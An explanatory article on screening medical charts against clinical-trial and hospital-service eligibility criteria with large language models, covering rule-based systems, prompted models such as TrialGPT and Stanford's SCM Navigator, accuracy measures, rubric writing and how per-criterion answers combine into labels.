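# Screening clinical charts against written eligibility criteria with large language models

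## What chart screening is and why language models are used for it

Chart screening is the review of medical records to find patients who meet written criteria. The criteria may set out who can join a clinical trial, who can receive a treatment or who needs a particular hospital service. A patient's chart is everything in the hospital's electronic health record for that person. Trained staff have traditionally read the charts. Since 2023, researchers and hospitals have also tried large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can process a physician's notes together with criteria written in ordinary English, then output whether the patient meets them and why.

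### Reading charts by hand

A clinical research coordinator usually screens the charts for a clinical trial, and may go through hundreds for one study. The coordinator looks in each chart for evidence on the trial's conditions for selecting patients, called eligibility criteria, one at a time, then records whether the patient appears to qualify. Meeting an inclusion criterion, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, counts toward selecting the patient, while meeting an exclusion criterion, such as a heart attack in the past six months, counts against it. The coordinator can check some criteria by looking at the date of birth. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cohort Discovery* that others require inference from the patient's history or from statements about what the patient does not have.

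Estimates of how long screening takes vary considerably. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 minutes for cases that needed manual review and 43 seconds when an AI system had filled in the screening form beforehand. AJMC (2025), a managed-care news outlet, reported that manual trial screening often takes more than 40 minutes per patient. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older estimate, from a 2012 study, of almost an hour for a late-stage cancer trial.

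Screening for a hospital service can be much quicker per chart, so the burden comes from the number of charts. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe about 120 charts a day that Stanford's case managers would otherwise check to find patients who could move to a unit for the less acutely ill. They estimate that this would take roughly four hours, or two minutes a chart.

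Slow screening is one reason that too few patients enroll in trials. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) cites figures showing that about 30% of randomized trials stop early, and that about 37% of those stop because of poor recruitment. The paper describes matching patients to trials as still largely manual.

### What a database search misses

To save its staff this reading, a hospital might first try a database search. Part of every chart is stored in coded fields, which hold values in a fixed format, such as a date of birth, a laboratory result, a diagnosis code or a medication order. A query can take seconds to list every patient over 50 with a given blood-sugar result.

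The rest of the chart is free text, such as progress notes by physicians and nurses and reports by radiologists. Much of the information needed to check eligibility criteria appears only there. Wornow and colleagues cite an estimate that over 80% of the information relevant to trial screening is in unstructured text. A query on the coded fields will miss a patient whose angina appears in a note as "recurrent chest pain" but has no matching diagnosis code.

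Searching the notes for keywords solves only part of the problem. A search for "drug abuse" also finds "no history of drug abuse", and a criterion may count a heart attack only if it happened within six months. Other criteria combine several findings. In *A rule-based approach to identify patient eligibility criteria for clinical trials*, Karystianis, Florez-Vargas and colleagues (2019) used a definition of advanced coronary artery disease that required at least two of four findings: two or more heart medications, a past heart attack, current angina, and past or present ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart). A person checking that criterion has to collect facts from several places in the chart and then combine them. In *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records*, Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues (2019) observed that complex criteria may not translate directly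 into database queries, so someone has to read the narrative.

### Hand-written rules and the 2018 n2c2 task

Early automated systems combined queries with simple text matching. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2010 study of five trials in which this approach saved between 165 and 1,329 hours of review. Later systems used more complex rules to interpret the notes, and a public competition in 2018 gave researchers a common way to compare these systems.

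The competition was the first track of the National NLP Clinical Challenges, or n2c2 (NLP stands for natural language processing). It was a shared task, in which the organizers gave every team the same data and scored the results in the same way. The data covered 288 patients with diabetes, each with two to five clinical notes stripped of identifying details. Teams could develop their systems on 202 of the patients, and the organizers kept the other 86 for the final evaluation. For every patient, a system had to decide whether each of 13 criteria was met, including current alcohol abuse, past abdominal surgery, the ability to speak English and a heart attack within six months.

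The entry by Karystianis and colleagues illustrates what hand-written rules involve. Two of the researchers compiled 14 dictionaries of medical terms, including 101 names for abdominal operations and 90 for major complications of diabetes. The team then wrote 288 rules (coincidentally also the number of patients). One rule looked for a word such as "patient", followed by a phrase like "with a history of", followed by any entry in the dictionary of diabetes complications. Short lists of words such as "no" and "not" helped the system ignore negated statements. The work took three weeks, and the system ranked 7th out of 45 submissions.

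According to *Implementation of a Cohort Retrieval System for Clinical Data Repositories*, the top systems in 2018 all used rules or a hybrid of rules and other methods. The organizers ranked entries by the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system gives an answer wrongly or misses cases where that answer was correct. The winner scored 0.91, and Karystianis and colleagues scored 0.89.

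Rules are harder to use outside a competition with one fixed list of criteria, though. Somebody has to write new dictionaries and rules for each new trial's criteria, and physicians at another hospital may phrase things differently. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) mentions a 2016 pilot of IBM's Watson system at the Mayo Clinic in which enrollment in breast cancer trials rose by 80%, but adds that systems of that generation often failed to generalize to other institutions, patient populations or trial protocols.

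### Language models and prompts

A large language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of language from a large body of text and produces new text in response to input text, called a prompt. In chart screening, the prompt contains instructions, the eligibility criteria and material from the patient's chart. The response gives a finding on each criterion or a single verdict on the patient, usually with an explanation. A model with enough medical writing in its training data can usually connect "diabetic nephropathy" to "complication of diabetes" without anyone having to write a rule that links them.

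Conventional machine learning also avoids hand-written rules, but it needs training for each task. People label a large set of charts with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its own answers match. Classifying by prompt skips this step. The hospital describes the task in words to a model that a company has already trained, without changing the model's settings. If the prompt also contains no worked examples, researchers call the approach zero-shot. When the criteria change, staff edit the prompt, but they still need some charts with known answers to test the new version.

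Prompted systems for trial screening began to appear in 2023. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one of the first, TrialGPT, and included a small user study in which two expert annotators screened patients for six cancer trials and spent about 43% less time when they used the system. A year later, Wornow and colleagues tested several models on the n2c2 data without giving them any examples. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 0.93, slightly above the 0.91 of the rule-based winner. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.80, and the open-source Llama-2 scored 0.67.

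The two-point gap between GPT-4 and the rules is small, and the labels were uncertain. The two medical experts who annotated the n2c2 patients had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The more important finding is that a general-purpose model matched a specialized system without anyone writing rules or training it for those 13 criteria.

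### The field today

Morrison and colleagues searched the literature from 2020 to 2025 and found 31 studies of trial matching with language models. Sixteen used synthetic patient data, fourteen used real data and one used both. In studies that compared models directly, GPT-4 did best, although it cost more to run. Reported costs for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranged from 2 cents to $15.88 per patient-trial pair. One research group cut its GPT-4 costs from the top of that range to the bottom, partly by retrieving only the relevant passages of the chart before prompting the model.

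Ghosh and colleagues are more critical in their survey. They argue that the public test sets are weak, and that nobody knows how well results carry over from one disease to another because most systems have been tested on only a few disease-specific trials. They also find that language models do better on single criteria than on whole trials. In one study of six stroke trials, a system scored 0.91 on individual criteria and 0.81 on overall eligibility.

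Evidence from routine use is only beginning to appear. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, ranks recruitment and eligibility assessment as the most mature use of AI in running trials, but cautions that TrialGPT's time savings had not yet been shown in routine work. Fang and colleagues have since used a successor, TrialGPT 2.0, in a working tumor board, a meeting where specialists discuss cancer patients and their options. From February through July 2026, the board considered 27 cases and chose 54 trial recommendations, including 37 that only the system had suggested. The researchers did not track which patients enrolled.

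### Screening for hospital services

Hospitals also screen charts outside research. They have written criteria for moving a patient to another unit, offering hospice care or bringing in a specialist team, and someone has to compare charts with those criteria. Shah and colleagues report that Stanford uses language models for all three. In each case, the model applies a fixed prompt to a fixed selection of chart data for a group of patients, and staff use the output to decide what to do. Physicians may reasonably depart from the criteria for a hospital service, which are closer to a summary of clinical judgement about who would benefit, whereas a trial's criteria are binding on everyone who enrolls. This difference affects how to read the evidence.

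Surgical co-management is a service of this last kind. A patient who comes in for a spinal operation may also have heart failure, diabetes or another chronic illness that the surgical team does not usually manage. Under co-management, a hospitalist, a physician who specializes in the care of inpatients, shares responsibility for the patient with the surgeons and manages those conditions and any medical complications around the time of the operation. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage*, cite research linking co-management to fewer complications, shorter stays and lower costs. But many hospitals rely on physicians to pick suitable patients by hand, and physicians differ in whom they pick.

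Wang and colleagues built SCM Navigator to do the first round of chart screening. Stanford has used it since September 2025 for patients in neurosurgery, orthopedics and otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery). The day before an operation, software collects the anesthesia team's pre-operative evaluation and the list of active medications and sends them with the criteria to OpenAI's language model o3-mini. The model returns a short explanation and one of three labels. Affirmative means the patient appears to qualify and should be reviewed first, Maybe marks a borderline case of lower priority, and Negative means the tool recommends no consultation. A hospitalist sees the label in the patient's record and makes the decision.

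### Measuring accuracy

Evaluators test such a tool by comparing its output with a reference label, a human judgement that they treat as the right answer. The simplest summary is the share of patients for whom the two agree, but this share can be high even when the tool misses every patient who meets a criterion. In the n2c2 evaluation, only three of the 86 patients met the criterion for current alcohol abuse. The rules written by Karystianis and colleagues identified none of them, but were still correct for 95% of patients because they gave the right answer for 82 of the other 83.

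Evaluators therefore use four measures that separate the different kinds of error. The table gives invented counts for a tool that screened 1,000 patients. If the tool uses three labels, "flagged" covers both Affirmative and Maybe.

| | Truly eligible | Truly ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly eligible patients whom the tool flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly ineligible patients whom it does not flag, here 640 of 800, or 80%. Each is calculated within one column of the table, so it describes how the tool performs on patients whose true status is known.

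A hospitalist looking at a flag does not know whether the patient is eligible, so they need the figures calculated across the table's rows. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are eligible, here 180 of 340, or 53%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are ineligible, here 640 of 660, or 97%.

The predictive values depend on how common eligibility is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients qualified and the tool kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 45 eligible patients and 190 ineligible ones. Its positive predictive value would drop from 53% to 19%. Its negative predictive value would rise above 99%, but a tool that flagged nobody would score 95% in the same group.

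## Turning written eligibility criteria into a rubric

Physicians usually write eligibility criteria for other physicians, who know from training and local habit roughly what a phrase like "significant heart disease" covers. A language model may interpret the phrase differently than its writers intended, and its interpretation may vary between patients. A rubric restates the criteria precisely enough that two people, or a person and a model, should reach the same answer from the same chart. Writing one means splitting criteria that contain several conditions, fixing time windows and thresholds, naming what counts as evidence, stating exceptions, and deciding which criteria are enough on their own to select a patient.

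### The Stanford criteria

Wang and colleagues based SCM Navigator's 16 criteria on published research and the experience of Stanford's hospitalists. The four criteria covering steroid use, asthma, biologic drugs and cancer treatment come from the hospitalists' experience alone. The table sorts all 16 by the kind of check each requires.

| Kind of check | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis | Stroke; heart failure; coronary artery disease, including heart attacks and procedures to restore blood flow; cardiac arrhythmia; diabetes; hypertension; dementia or cognitive impairment; Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis; chronic kidney disease or dialysis; obstructive sleep apnea |
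| A diagnosis or a long-term treatment | Adrenal insufficiency or chronic steroid use |
| A diagnosis with a time window | Asthma with exacerbations in the last 12 months |
| Two conditions together | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and on controller medications |
| An entry on the active medication list | Biologics; cancer treatment |
| A count | Over 2 medical diagnoses |

The sleep apnea criterion requires only a diagnosis, though a reader still has to decide whether a high score on a screening questionnaire counts without a sleep study. For asthma, the reader also needs a date and a definition of an exacerbation, which could mean anything from a bad week to a hospital stay. The COPD criterion combines two facts that may be in different documents. A physician's note may give the diagnosis, while the medication list shows whether the patient takes a controller, a daily drug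 that keeps symptoms down.

Biologics are drugs made from living cells, such as monoclonal antibodies. Checking for them means looking up the drugs on the medication list, which will show a name like adalimumab rather than the word "biologic". The criterion "over 2 medical diagnoses" is the hardest of the 16 to apply consistently. If high cholesterol, acid reflux and an old fracture all count, many older surgical patients qualify.

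### Splitting compound criteria

The COPD criterion is easier to apply as two questions: does the patient have COPD, and does the patient take a controller medication? But the rubric has to require a yes to both. If the questions were separate entries on a list where meeting one criterion can be enough, the rubric would flag patients with mild, untreated COPD. It would also flag asthma patients who have never had COPD, because some of the same inhalers treat both diseases.

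Exclusion criteria can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a trial excludes patients who have both diabetes and kidney disease. Splitting this into two exclusion criteria would turn away everyone with either condition. The same split changes nothing if the trial excludes patients with diabetes or kidney disease. After a model splits an exclusion criterion, the clinical trial search system described in *SatIR* (2026) uses a further prompt to check whether the parts still describe the same set of patients as the original.

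Another safeguard is to let people inspect how the model has interpreted each criterion. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system in which a language model translates a trial's criteria into logical formulas and a separate program checks whether the patient satisfies them. The model may mistranslate a criterion, as the paper acknowledges, and the program would then apply the wrong rule. But a reader who notices a problem can trace it to the trial's text and correct the translation.

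Leaving long criteria whole has its own risks. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with oncologists at a French cancer center. The study, PANCR-AI, covered 85 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer. The researchers paired each patient with every trial open when the tumor board discussed the case, which gave 341 patient-trial pairs across 12 trials. Two oncologists independently checked each criterion against the tumor board's report, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much smaller Mistral-7B worked from the same reports.

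The models found between 83.3% and 92.2% of the eligible pairs and correctly rejected about 92% of the ineligible ones. Their answers differed from the oncologists' more often on longer criteria, whether length was measured in words or characters. No other characteristic of the criteria that the researchers examined was significantly associated with errors.

Length itself may not be the cause, because a long criterion is also more likely to contain several conditions, an exception or a time limit, any of which could cause errors. Claessens and colleagues did not compare long criteria with shorter versions of the same rules, so their result is a reason to try splitting long criteria but does not prove that splitting works. Their study was also small, and they did not adjust statistically for testing several characteristics at once.

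More direct evidence comes from a related task, screening research papers for literature reviews. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a criterion that combined a check on a paper's language with a check on its content. The models lost the result of the language check completely. The paper recommends limiting each criterion to one condition and explaining acronyms. Rewording made several criteria easier for models to interpret, but the average F1 score rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, so unclear wording was a small part of that task's difficulty.

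Some criteria have to be left out of the rubric. Claessens and colleagues removed those on life expectancy, contraception, consent and biological samples because the tumor board reports contained no such information. For one trial, this left six inclusion criteria, about a third of the original number. A patient who passes such a rubric has met only some of the trial's criteria, and staff need to check the rest another way.

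### Dates, evidence and exceptions

Once the conditions are separate, each one needs enough detail for someone to check it. VERDICT's format is a useful model. It gives every condition a type (such as a diagnosis, a medication or a laboratory value), a set of possible values (yes or no, a number, a date), a description in words, and a link to its source sentence in the trial document.

Many criteria include time windows. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 650 criteria from 36 trials, and 268 (41%) specified a time frame. Each window needs a date to count from. "The last 12 months" could run back from the day of screening, the day of surgery or the date of the latest note, and for a patient whose asthma flared up 12 months ago, the answer depends on which date is used.

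The rubric also has to define its terms. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), another study of screening research papers, traced many disagreements between models and people to criteria that left a concept's boundaries undefined, such as what counts as "industry". It advises writing down both the definition and the boundary cases. To find unclear criteria, it suggests running several models and checking the items they disagree on, since at least one model must be wrong about each.

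Wang and colleagues handled boundary cases by adding exceptions to their prompt. Premature ventricular contractions, which are usually harmless extra heartbeats, do not count as a serious arrhythmia. Anxiety, depression and insomnia do not count as dementia. A past cancer does not meet the cancer-treatment criterion, which covers only current medication.

The prompt differs from the published list in other ways too. It has 14 numbered criteria, ten leading to Affirmative and four to Maybe. Sleep apnea, COPD, asthma, and adrenal insufficiency or steroid use are no longer enough on their own and count only toward a total of three or more serious conditions, which leads to Maybe. The prompt also omits chronic kidney disease and the requirement that a COPD patient take controller medication. Many patients with chronic kidney disease would still qualify through diabetes or hypertension. Gaps in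 the criteria later proved to be the most common reason for the tool's apparent misses.

Two careful readers would still disagree about a few entries. Hypertension is listed under Affirmative and well-controlled hypertension under Maybe. But the Maybe criteria apply only to patients who meet none of the Affirmative ones, so anyone following the prompt literally would never reach the entry for well-controlled hypertension. A patient in remission from breast cancer who still takes tamoxifen fits one of the Maybe criteria, but arguably also meets the Affirmative criterion for current cancer medication. Another entry expands CMY as "chronic metabolic syndrome", but it appears beside two forms of heart failure, so CMY more likely means cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. A model that followed the entry as written could flag the wrong patients.

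### Three illustrative rewrites

The rewrites below are illustrations. They are not Stanford's wording, and no hospital has tested them.

| Criterion on the Stanford list | Illustrative rewrite |
|---|---|
| Asthma with exacerbations in the last 12 months | Met if the chart records asthma and at least one exacerbation in the 365 days before the planned surgery. An exacerbation is a flare-up that led to steroid tablets or injections, an emergency visit or a hospital stay. A refill of a rescue inhaler does not count. |
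| COPD and on controller medications | Met if a note gives COPD, emphysema or chronic bronchitis as a current diagnosis and the active medication list includes a daily maintenance inhaler. A rescue inhaler such as albuterol does not count. |
| Over 2 medical diagnoses | Met if the chart records at least three of the following as current conditions: sleep apnea, COPD, asthma, chronic kidney disease, adrenal insufficiency, cirrhosis, rheumatoid arthritis, lupus. Count each disease once, even if the chart uses several names for it. |

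Each rewrite settles a clinical question that the hospitalists would have to decide. The drawback is clearest in the third, which uses a closed list. Two readers should nearly always reach the same count, but a patient with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and severe anemia now scores zero. Stanford's prompt names several conditions as examples and requires that any others be "relatively serious", which catches more unusual patients but leaves more to the model's judgement.

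### Rules that belong in code

Some rules don't need a language model. SCM Navigator uses coded fields in the health record to assign Negative in three situations: the patient is having an outpatient procedure with no planned admission or overnight observation, the operation is at a site other than Stanford's main hospital, or the patient belongs to the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, an outside physician group with its own hospitalists. None of these depends on how ill the patient is, and the data are already coded, so ordinary code can apply the rules consistently with very little computation.

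In the classification by Callies and colleagues, 194 of 650 trial criteria (30%) could be checked from codes, numbers or plain yes-or-no entries. The other 456 required someone to interpret free text. GPT-4o did the sorting, so these figures are estimates.

Code can still help with criteria that depend on free text, if the model extracts the facts and the code applies the rule. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* describes such a system for an Alzheimer's drug. The model extracts the relevant facts from consultation reports, and a Python program assigns the patient to one of three eligibility classes. The developers added lists of permitted exceptions to the program so that, for example, an immunosuppressant cream does not rule a patient out.

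This arrangement leaves arithmetic and counting to code instead of the model. Callies and colleagues give an example of GPT-4o accepting a lung-function result of 82% as falling between 40% and 80%. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested nine models on counting and logical filtering in tables of emergency department visits, and titled their paper *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*. For the asthma criterion, a model could find the date of the last exacerbation and code could do the subtraction. For the count of diagnoses, the model could list the conditions and code could count them.

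Eligibility rules written as code repeat their writer's omissions. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, tested a system with seven criteria for a hypothetical pancreatic cancer trial, most of them numerical limits such as a bilirubin level of at most 1.2 mg/dL. A model extracted the values, and fixed rules then classified the patients. On one set of 30 invented cases, the output disagreed with more than half of the answer key because the rules recognized only "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", while many of the cases said "pancreatic cancer". After Kern added the second term, the system classified all 90 test cases correctly. That shows the rules worked as designed, but the cases were far easier than real charts because they were two or three sentences long and written around the same seven criteria.

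Choosing the right codes for a database search is even harder. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, used GPT-4 to turn trial criteria into queries and ran some of them on the records of nearly five million patients at a hospital in Seoul. They compared the patients these queries found with the patients found by expert-validated definitions, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in at least one. A score of 1 means the groups are identical.

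The score was 0.81 for type 1 diabetes, 0.18 for uncontrolled hypertension, 0.03 for type 2 diabetes and zero for pregnancy. In the type 2 diabetes comparison, one group was a subset of the other and only about 3% of its size. GPT-4 is an old model, but the danger applies to newer models too, because a query with the wrong codes still runs and returns a plausible list of patients. Somebody has to check the codes before relying on the query.

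### The dispute over rewriting

Settling an ambiguity in the criteria can change who qualifies. For a hospital service, the hospitalists responsible for the criteria can approve the new wording. But a trial's criteria have been through scientific and ethical review, and the staff who screen patients have no authority to loosen or tighten them.

The main evidence for rewriting criteria comes from Wornow and colleagues. Before testing GPT-4 on the n2c2 data, they looked at a few patients who met each criterion and a few who did not, then revised the definitions by hand. The revisions raised the share of met criteria that GPT-4 identified from 74% to 92%, and its precision (the share of its "met" answers that were correct) from 89% to 91%. The weaker GPT-3.5 gained more, identifying 82% of met criteria instead of 48%, with no loss of precision.

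Some of these revisions only clarified an existing rule. The new definition of advanced coronary artery disease repeats that a patient needs at least two of the four findings and adds an instruction to be strict. Other revisions widened the rule. The original definition of a major diabetes complication listed six conditions, but the revised version treats them as examples and also counts any combination of conditions that implies severe diabetes. For dietary supplements, the researchers told the model to be lenient and always to count calcium carbonate, which many people take as an antacid. Changes like these brought GPT-4's answers closer to the experts' labels for the n2c2 patients, but in a real trial they could admit people whom the written criteria exclude.

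Callies and colleagues object to relying on rewritten criteria. They argue that having experts refine the wording for every trial is impractical for a tool meant to work across many trials. They considered having a language model do the rewriting but decided against it because changing criteria that have already been rigorously scrutinized could have unintended consequences.

Their own results suggest that criteria need less rewording when the model is better. Using o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, they got 93% of answers right on n2c2 data without having experts refine the criteria. This is close to GPT-4's result with the revised definitions, although the two teams evaluated different numbers of patients. However, the o1 team's system still rewrites some trial criteria, because the prompt for separating a trial's criteria has the model keep any criterion with several conditions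 in one piece and explain it in plain English.

A reasonable compromise is to take clarifications from the trial's documents. Wornow and colleagues point out that sponsors' full protocols define the criteria in much more detail than the short descriptions in the n2c2 data. If the protocol leaves a question open, the investigator can answer it. The rubric can show the original sentence beside the clarified one, and the team can then run both versions on the same charts and review every patient whose answer changes.

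Even a one-word synonym deserves this check. Kern treated "pancreatic cancer" and "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" as the same disease, which was harmless in test cases written for that trial. But doctors also use "pancreatic cancer" for neuroendocrine tumors, which behave differently and need different treatment. When Claessens and colleagues selected patients from their hospital's database of pancreatic malignancies, they had to remove 10 of the first 141 because they had neuroendocrine tumors.

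## What Affirmative, Maybe and Negative mean and how criteria combine into one label

A rubric yields an answer for each criterion, but a hospitalist looking through the next day's operations needs one label per patient. This requires a definition of each label and a rule for combining the answers. SCM Navigator uses a simple rule under which meeting a single criterion can be enough. Clinical trials usually require a patient to satisfy every criterion, so missing information and small errors matter much more.

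### Stanford's definitions

The prompt that Wang and colleagues published with their study ends by defining the three labels. The model should answer Affirmative if the patient "meets one or more of the Affirmative eligibility criteria". A patient who meets none of those ten criteria is a Maybe if they meet at least one of the four Maybe criteria, and Negative otherwise.

Meeting one criterion is therefore enough for an Affirmative label. A patient whose only illness is diabetes gets the same label as a patient with diabetes, heart failure and a past stroke. The difference appears only in the explanation, which must include a summary of the patient's problems, a direct quote from the note and the number of each criterion met.

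Reviewing a Maybe is optional, but Wang and colleagues counted both Affirmative and Maybe as positive when calculating accuracy, because both labels are meant to prompt human review.

A patient labeled Negative may still be ill. If an outside physician group looks after a patient, code assigns Negative whatever the chart contains, even if the patient has severe heart failure. A patient can also be Negative because the record lacks information. Every case comes with instructions to give a negative response when the chart does not directly support a criterion, and to note that there may not have been enough information.

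### What Maybe can mean

"Maybe" on a screening list can mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response from the reviewer. The cases below are invented.

A man awaiting a knee replacement has early prostate cancer, which his urologist is monitoring without treatment. The chart is complete and the model has read it correctly. He is a borderline case under Stanford's criteria because an active cancer without cancer medication counts only toward Maybe. Reading the chart again will not change the label, so the hospitalist has to judge whether he would benefit from shared care.

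The pre-operative note for a woman awaiting spinal surgery reads "cardiac history: see cardiology letter", but the model did not receive the letter. She may have serious heart failure or no heart disease at all. Clinical judgement is of little use until somebody reads the letter, which will probably make her label obvious.

Another patient's note lists "PAF", short for paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, and the model returns Affirmative on one run and Negative on the next. The information is in the chart, but the model's reading of it is unreliable. The hospitalist can settle the question by reading one line, but the developers also need to know because the same abbreviation will appear in other charts.

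Stanford's written definition of Maybe covers only borderline patients like the man with prostate cancer, but the label can also result from a technical failure. A second call to the model converts its free-text response into fixed fields, and the software defaults to Maybe if the conversion fails. Missing information can instead lead to a Negative, with an explanation that should begin with advice to review the patient manually. A hospitalist who opens only the flagged cases will not see that advice.

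Other researchers use the middle label differently. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, a study at the University Hospital Bonn, has a class called "potentially eligible" for patients whose report contains no reason to exclude them but lacks something essential, such as an MRI report or a test for amyloid, the protein that lecanemab targets. The clinicians who set the reference labels put 43 of 99 test patients in this class. Many of these patients need a test before anyone can decide. In TrialGPT's small user study, annotators could answer only "No", for a patient who was definitely ineligible, or "Maybe", the most favorable answer available, for anyone worth investigating further.

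Developers can avoid this confusion by storing a reason beside each label. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system for checking medical bills that gives every result a code for its basis. The system also separates "not supported", such as an item billed more often than the rules allow, from "not evaluable", such as an item with no applicable rule. A chart screening tool could use similar codes for a borderline patient, a missing record, an unstable reading and a software failure.

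### Labels for single criteria

The answers on individual criteria need equally careful definitions. If a trial excludes pregnant patients, a program that adds up the "met" answers would count pregnancy toward eligibility.

Separating inclusion and exclusion criteria does not fully solve the problem, because trial documents word exclusion criteria inconsistently. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, the TrialGPT paper, gives three wordings of the same exclusion. The table shows how each would apply to a patient who is not pregnant.

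| Wording of the exclusion criterion | Is it "met", read literally? | TrialGPT's label |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | No | Not excluded |
| The patient should not be pregnant | Yes | Not excluded |
| Pregnant patients will be excluded | Unclear, since this describes the trial and not the patient | Not excluded |

A program that rejected everyone who "met" an exclusion criterion would wrongly reject this patient under the second wording. TrialGPT avoids this because its labels give the consequence for the patient. The model labels an inclusion criterion "included" or "not included" and an exclusion criterion "excluded" or "not excluded". It can also label either kind "not enough information" or "not applicable".

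Three physicians checked GPT-4's answers for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and found it right on 90% of inclusion criteria and 86% of exclusion criteria. It was reliable when a patient was clearly excluded, but it still tended to confuse the other exclusion labels, "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable". The researchers also reviewed 26 predictions that the physicians had marked as incorrect, and attributed about 27% of them to unclear or overlapping label definitions.

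Some of these mix-ups are harmless. A man remains a candidate whether a pregnancy criterion is labeled "not excluded" or "not applicable" for him. Confusing "not excluded" with "not enough information" is more serious, because it can hide missing information that somebody needs to find.

SCM Navigator's prompt asks only for the numbers of the criteria that the patient meets, so the output doesn't show which criteria the model could not decide. To combine answers correctly when information is missing, a program needs each criterion marked as met, not met or unknown.

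### Combining answers when some are unknown

The table gives the combined result for two criteria, in either order. Every criterion counts as a requirement, so "met" on an exclusion criterion means the patient is not excluded. Logicians call this system strong Kleene logic.

| One criterion | The other criterion | Any criterion suffices | All must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Met | Met |
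| Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An unknown answer matters only if it could change the result. However many criteria there are, one "met" decides the result when any criterion suffices, and one "not met" decides it when all must hold.

A 68-year-old woman has diabetes but not hypertension. Her note mentions swollen ankles and a heart scan but not the scan's result, so it is unclear whether she has heart failure. She qualifies for a hospital service that accepts patients with any one of diabetes, hypertension or heart failure, whatever the scan showed, because she has diabetes. She is ineligible for a trial that requires all three, again whatever the scan showed, because she does not have hypertension. The scan result would decide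 her eligibility for the trial if she also had hypertension, and for the hospital service if she had neither diabetes nor hypertension.

Criteria that require a count work similarly. One of Stanford's Maybe criteria requires three or more serious conditions from a group that includes sleep apnea, COPD and asthma with a recent flare-up. A patient with sleep apnea, COPD and an undated asthma flare-up has two confirmed conditions and one possible one, so the result is unknown until someone finds the date. If the patient had only sleep apnea and the undated flare-up, the total could not reach three, so the date would not matter.

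Some formal definitions of trial matching leave out the unknown value. In Ghosh and colleagues' definition, each criterion either matches the patient or does not. Any match on an exclusion criterion makes the patient ineligible, however many inclusion criteria they meet. A program that follows this definition must treat every gap in the record as a yes or a no. If it treats every gap as a no, missing information counts against the patient on an inclusion criterion and in their favor on an exclusion criterion.

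The Bonn classifier applies the "all must hold" rule and allows for unknowns. A patient with one documented contraindication is not eligible, even if other results are missing. A patient is eligible only if the report shows that every inclusion criterion is met and contains no exclusion. All other patients are potentially eligible.

Each hospital has to decide how to label an unknown result, which depends partly on how it scores criteria the record doesn't mention. Under Stanford's two tiers, a patient with an untreated active cancer meets a Maybe criterion, but if their cardiac history is missing, the correct label might be Affirmative. The explanation then needs to mention both the cancer and the missing history.

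### How errors add up

Even when the chart is complete, the model will get some criteria wrong. Suppose a trial has 14 criteria and the model is right on each one 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 14 answers are right for a given patient is 0.95^14, or 49%. That chance rises to 87% if accuracy per criterion is 99%, and falls to 23% if it is 90%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The share of patients with every answer right could range from 30%, if each error fell on a different patient, to 95%, if all the errors fell on the same few patients, perhaps those with the worst notes. Accuracy also varies between criteria. Claessens and colleagues found that their models disagreed with oncologists more often on longer ones. If errors were independent, this variation would lower the share of patients with every answer right, even at the same average accuracy.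 For example, 13 criteria at 98% and one at 56% still average 95%, but all 14 answers would be right for only 43% of patients.

A label can be right even when the model misjudges some criteria. When all criteria must hold, one correct "not met" is enough to label an ineligible patient correctly, but a single mistake can exclude an eligible one. Errors therefore tend to lower sensitivity. When meeting any one criterion is enough, errors tend to lower specificity. For example, if the model judges each of ten criteria correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a patient who meets none of them has about a 40% chance of at least one false "met".

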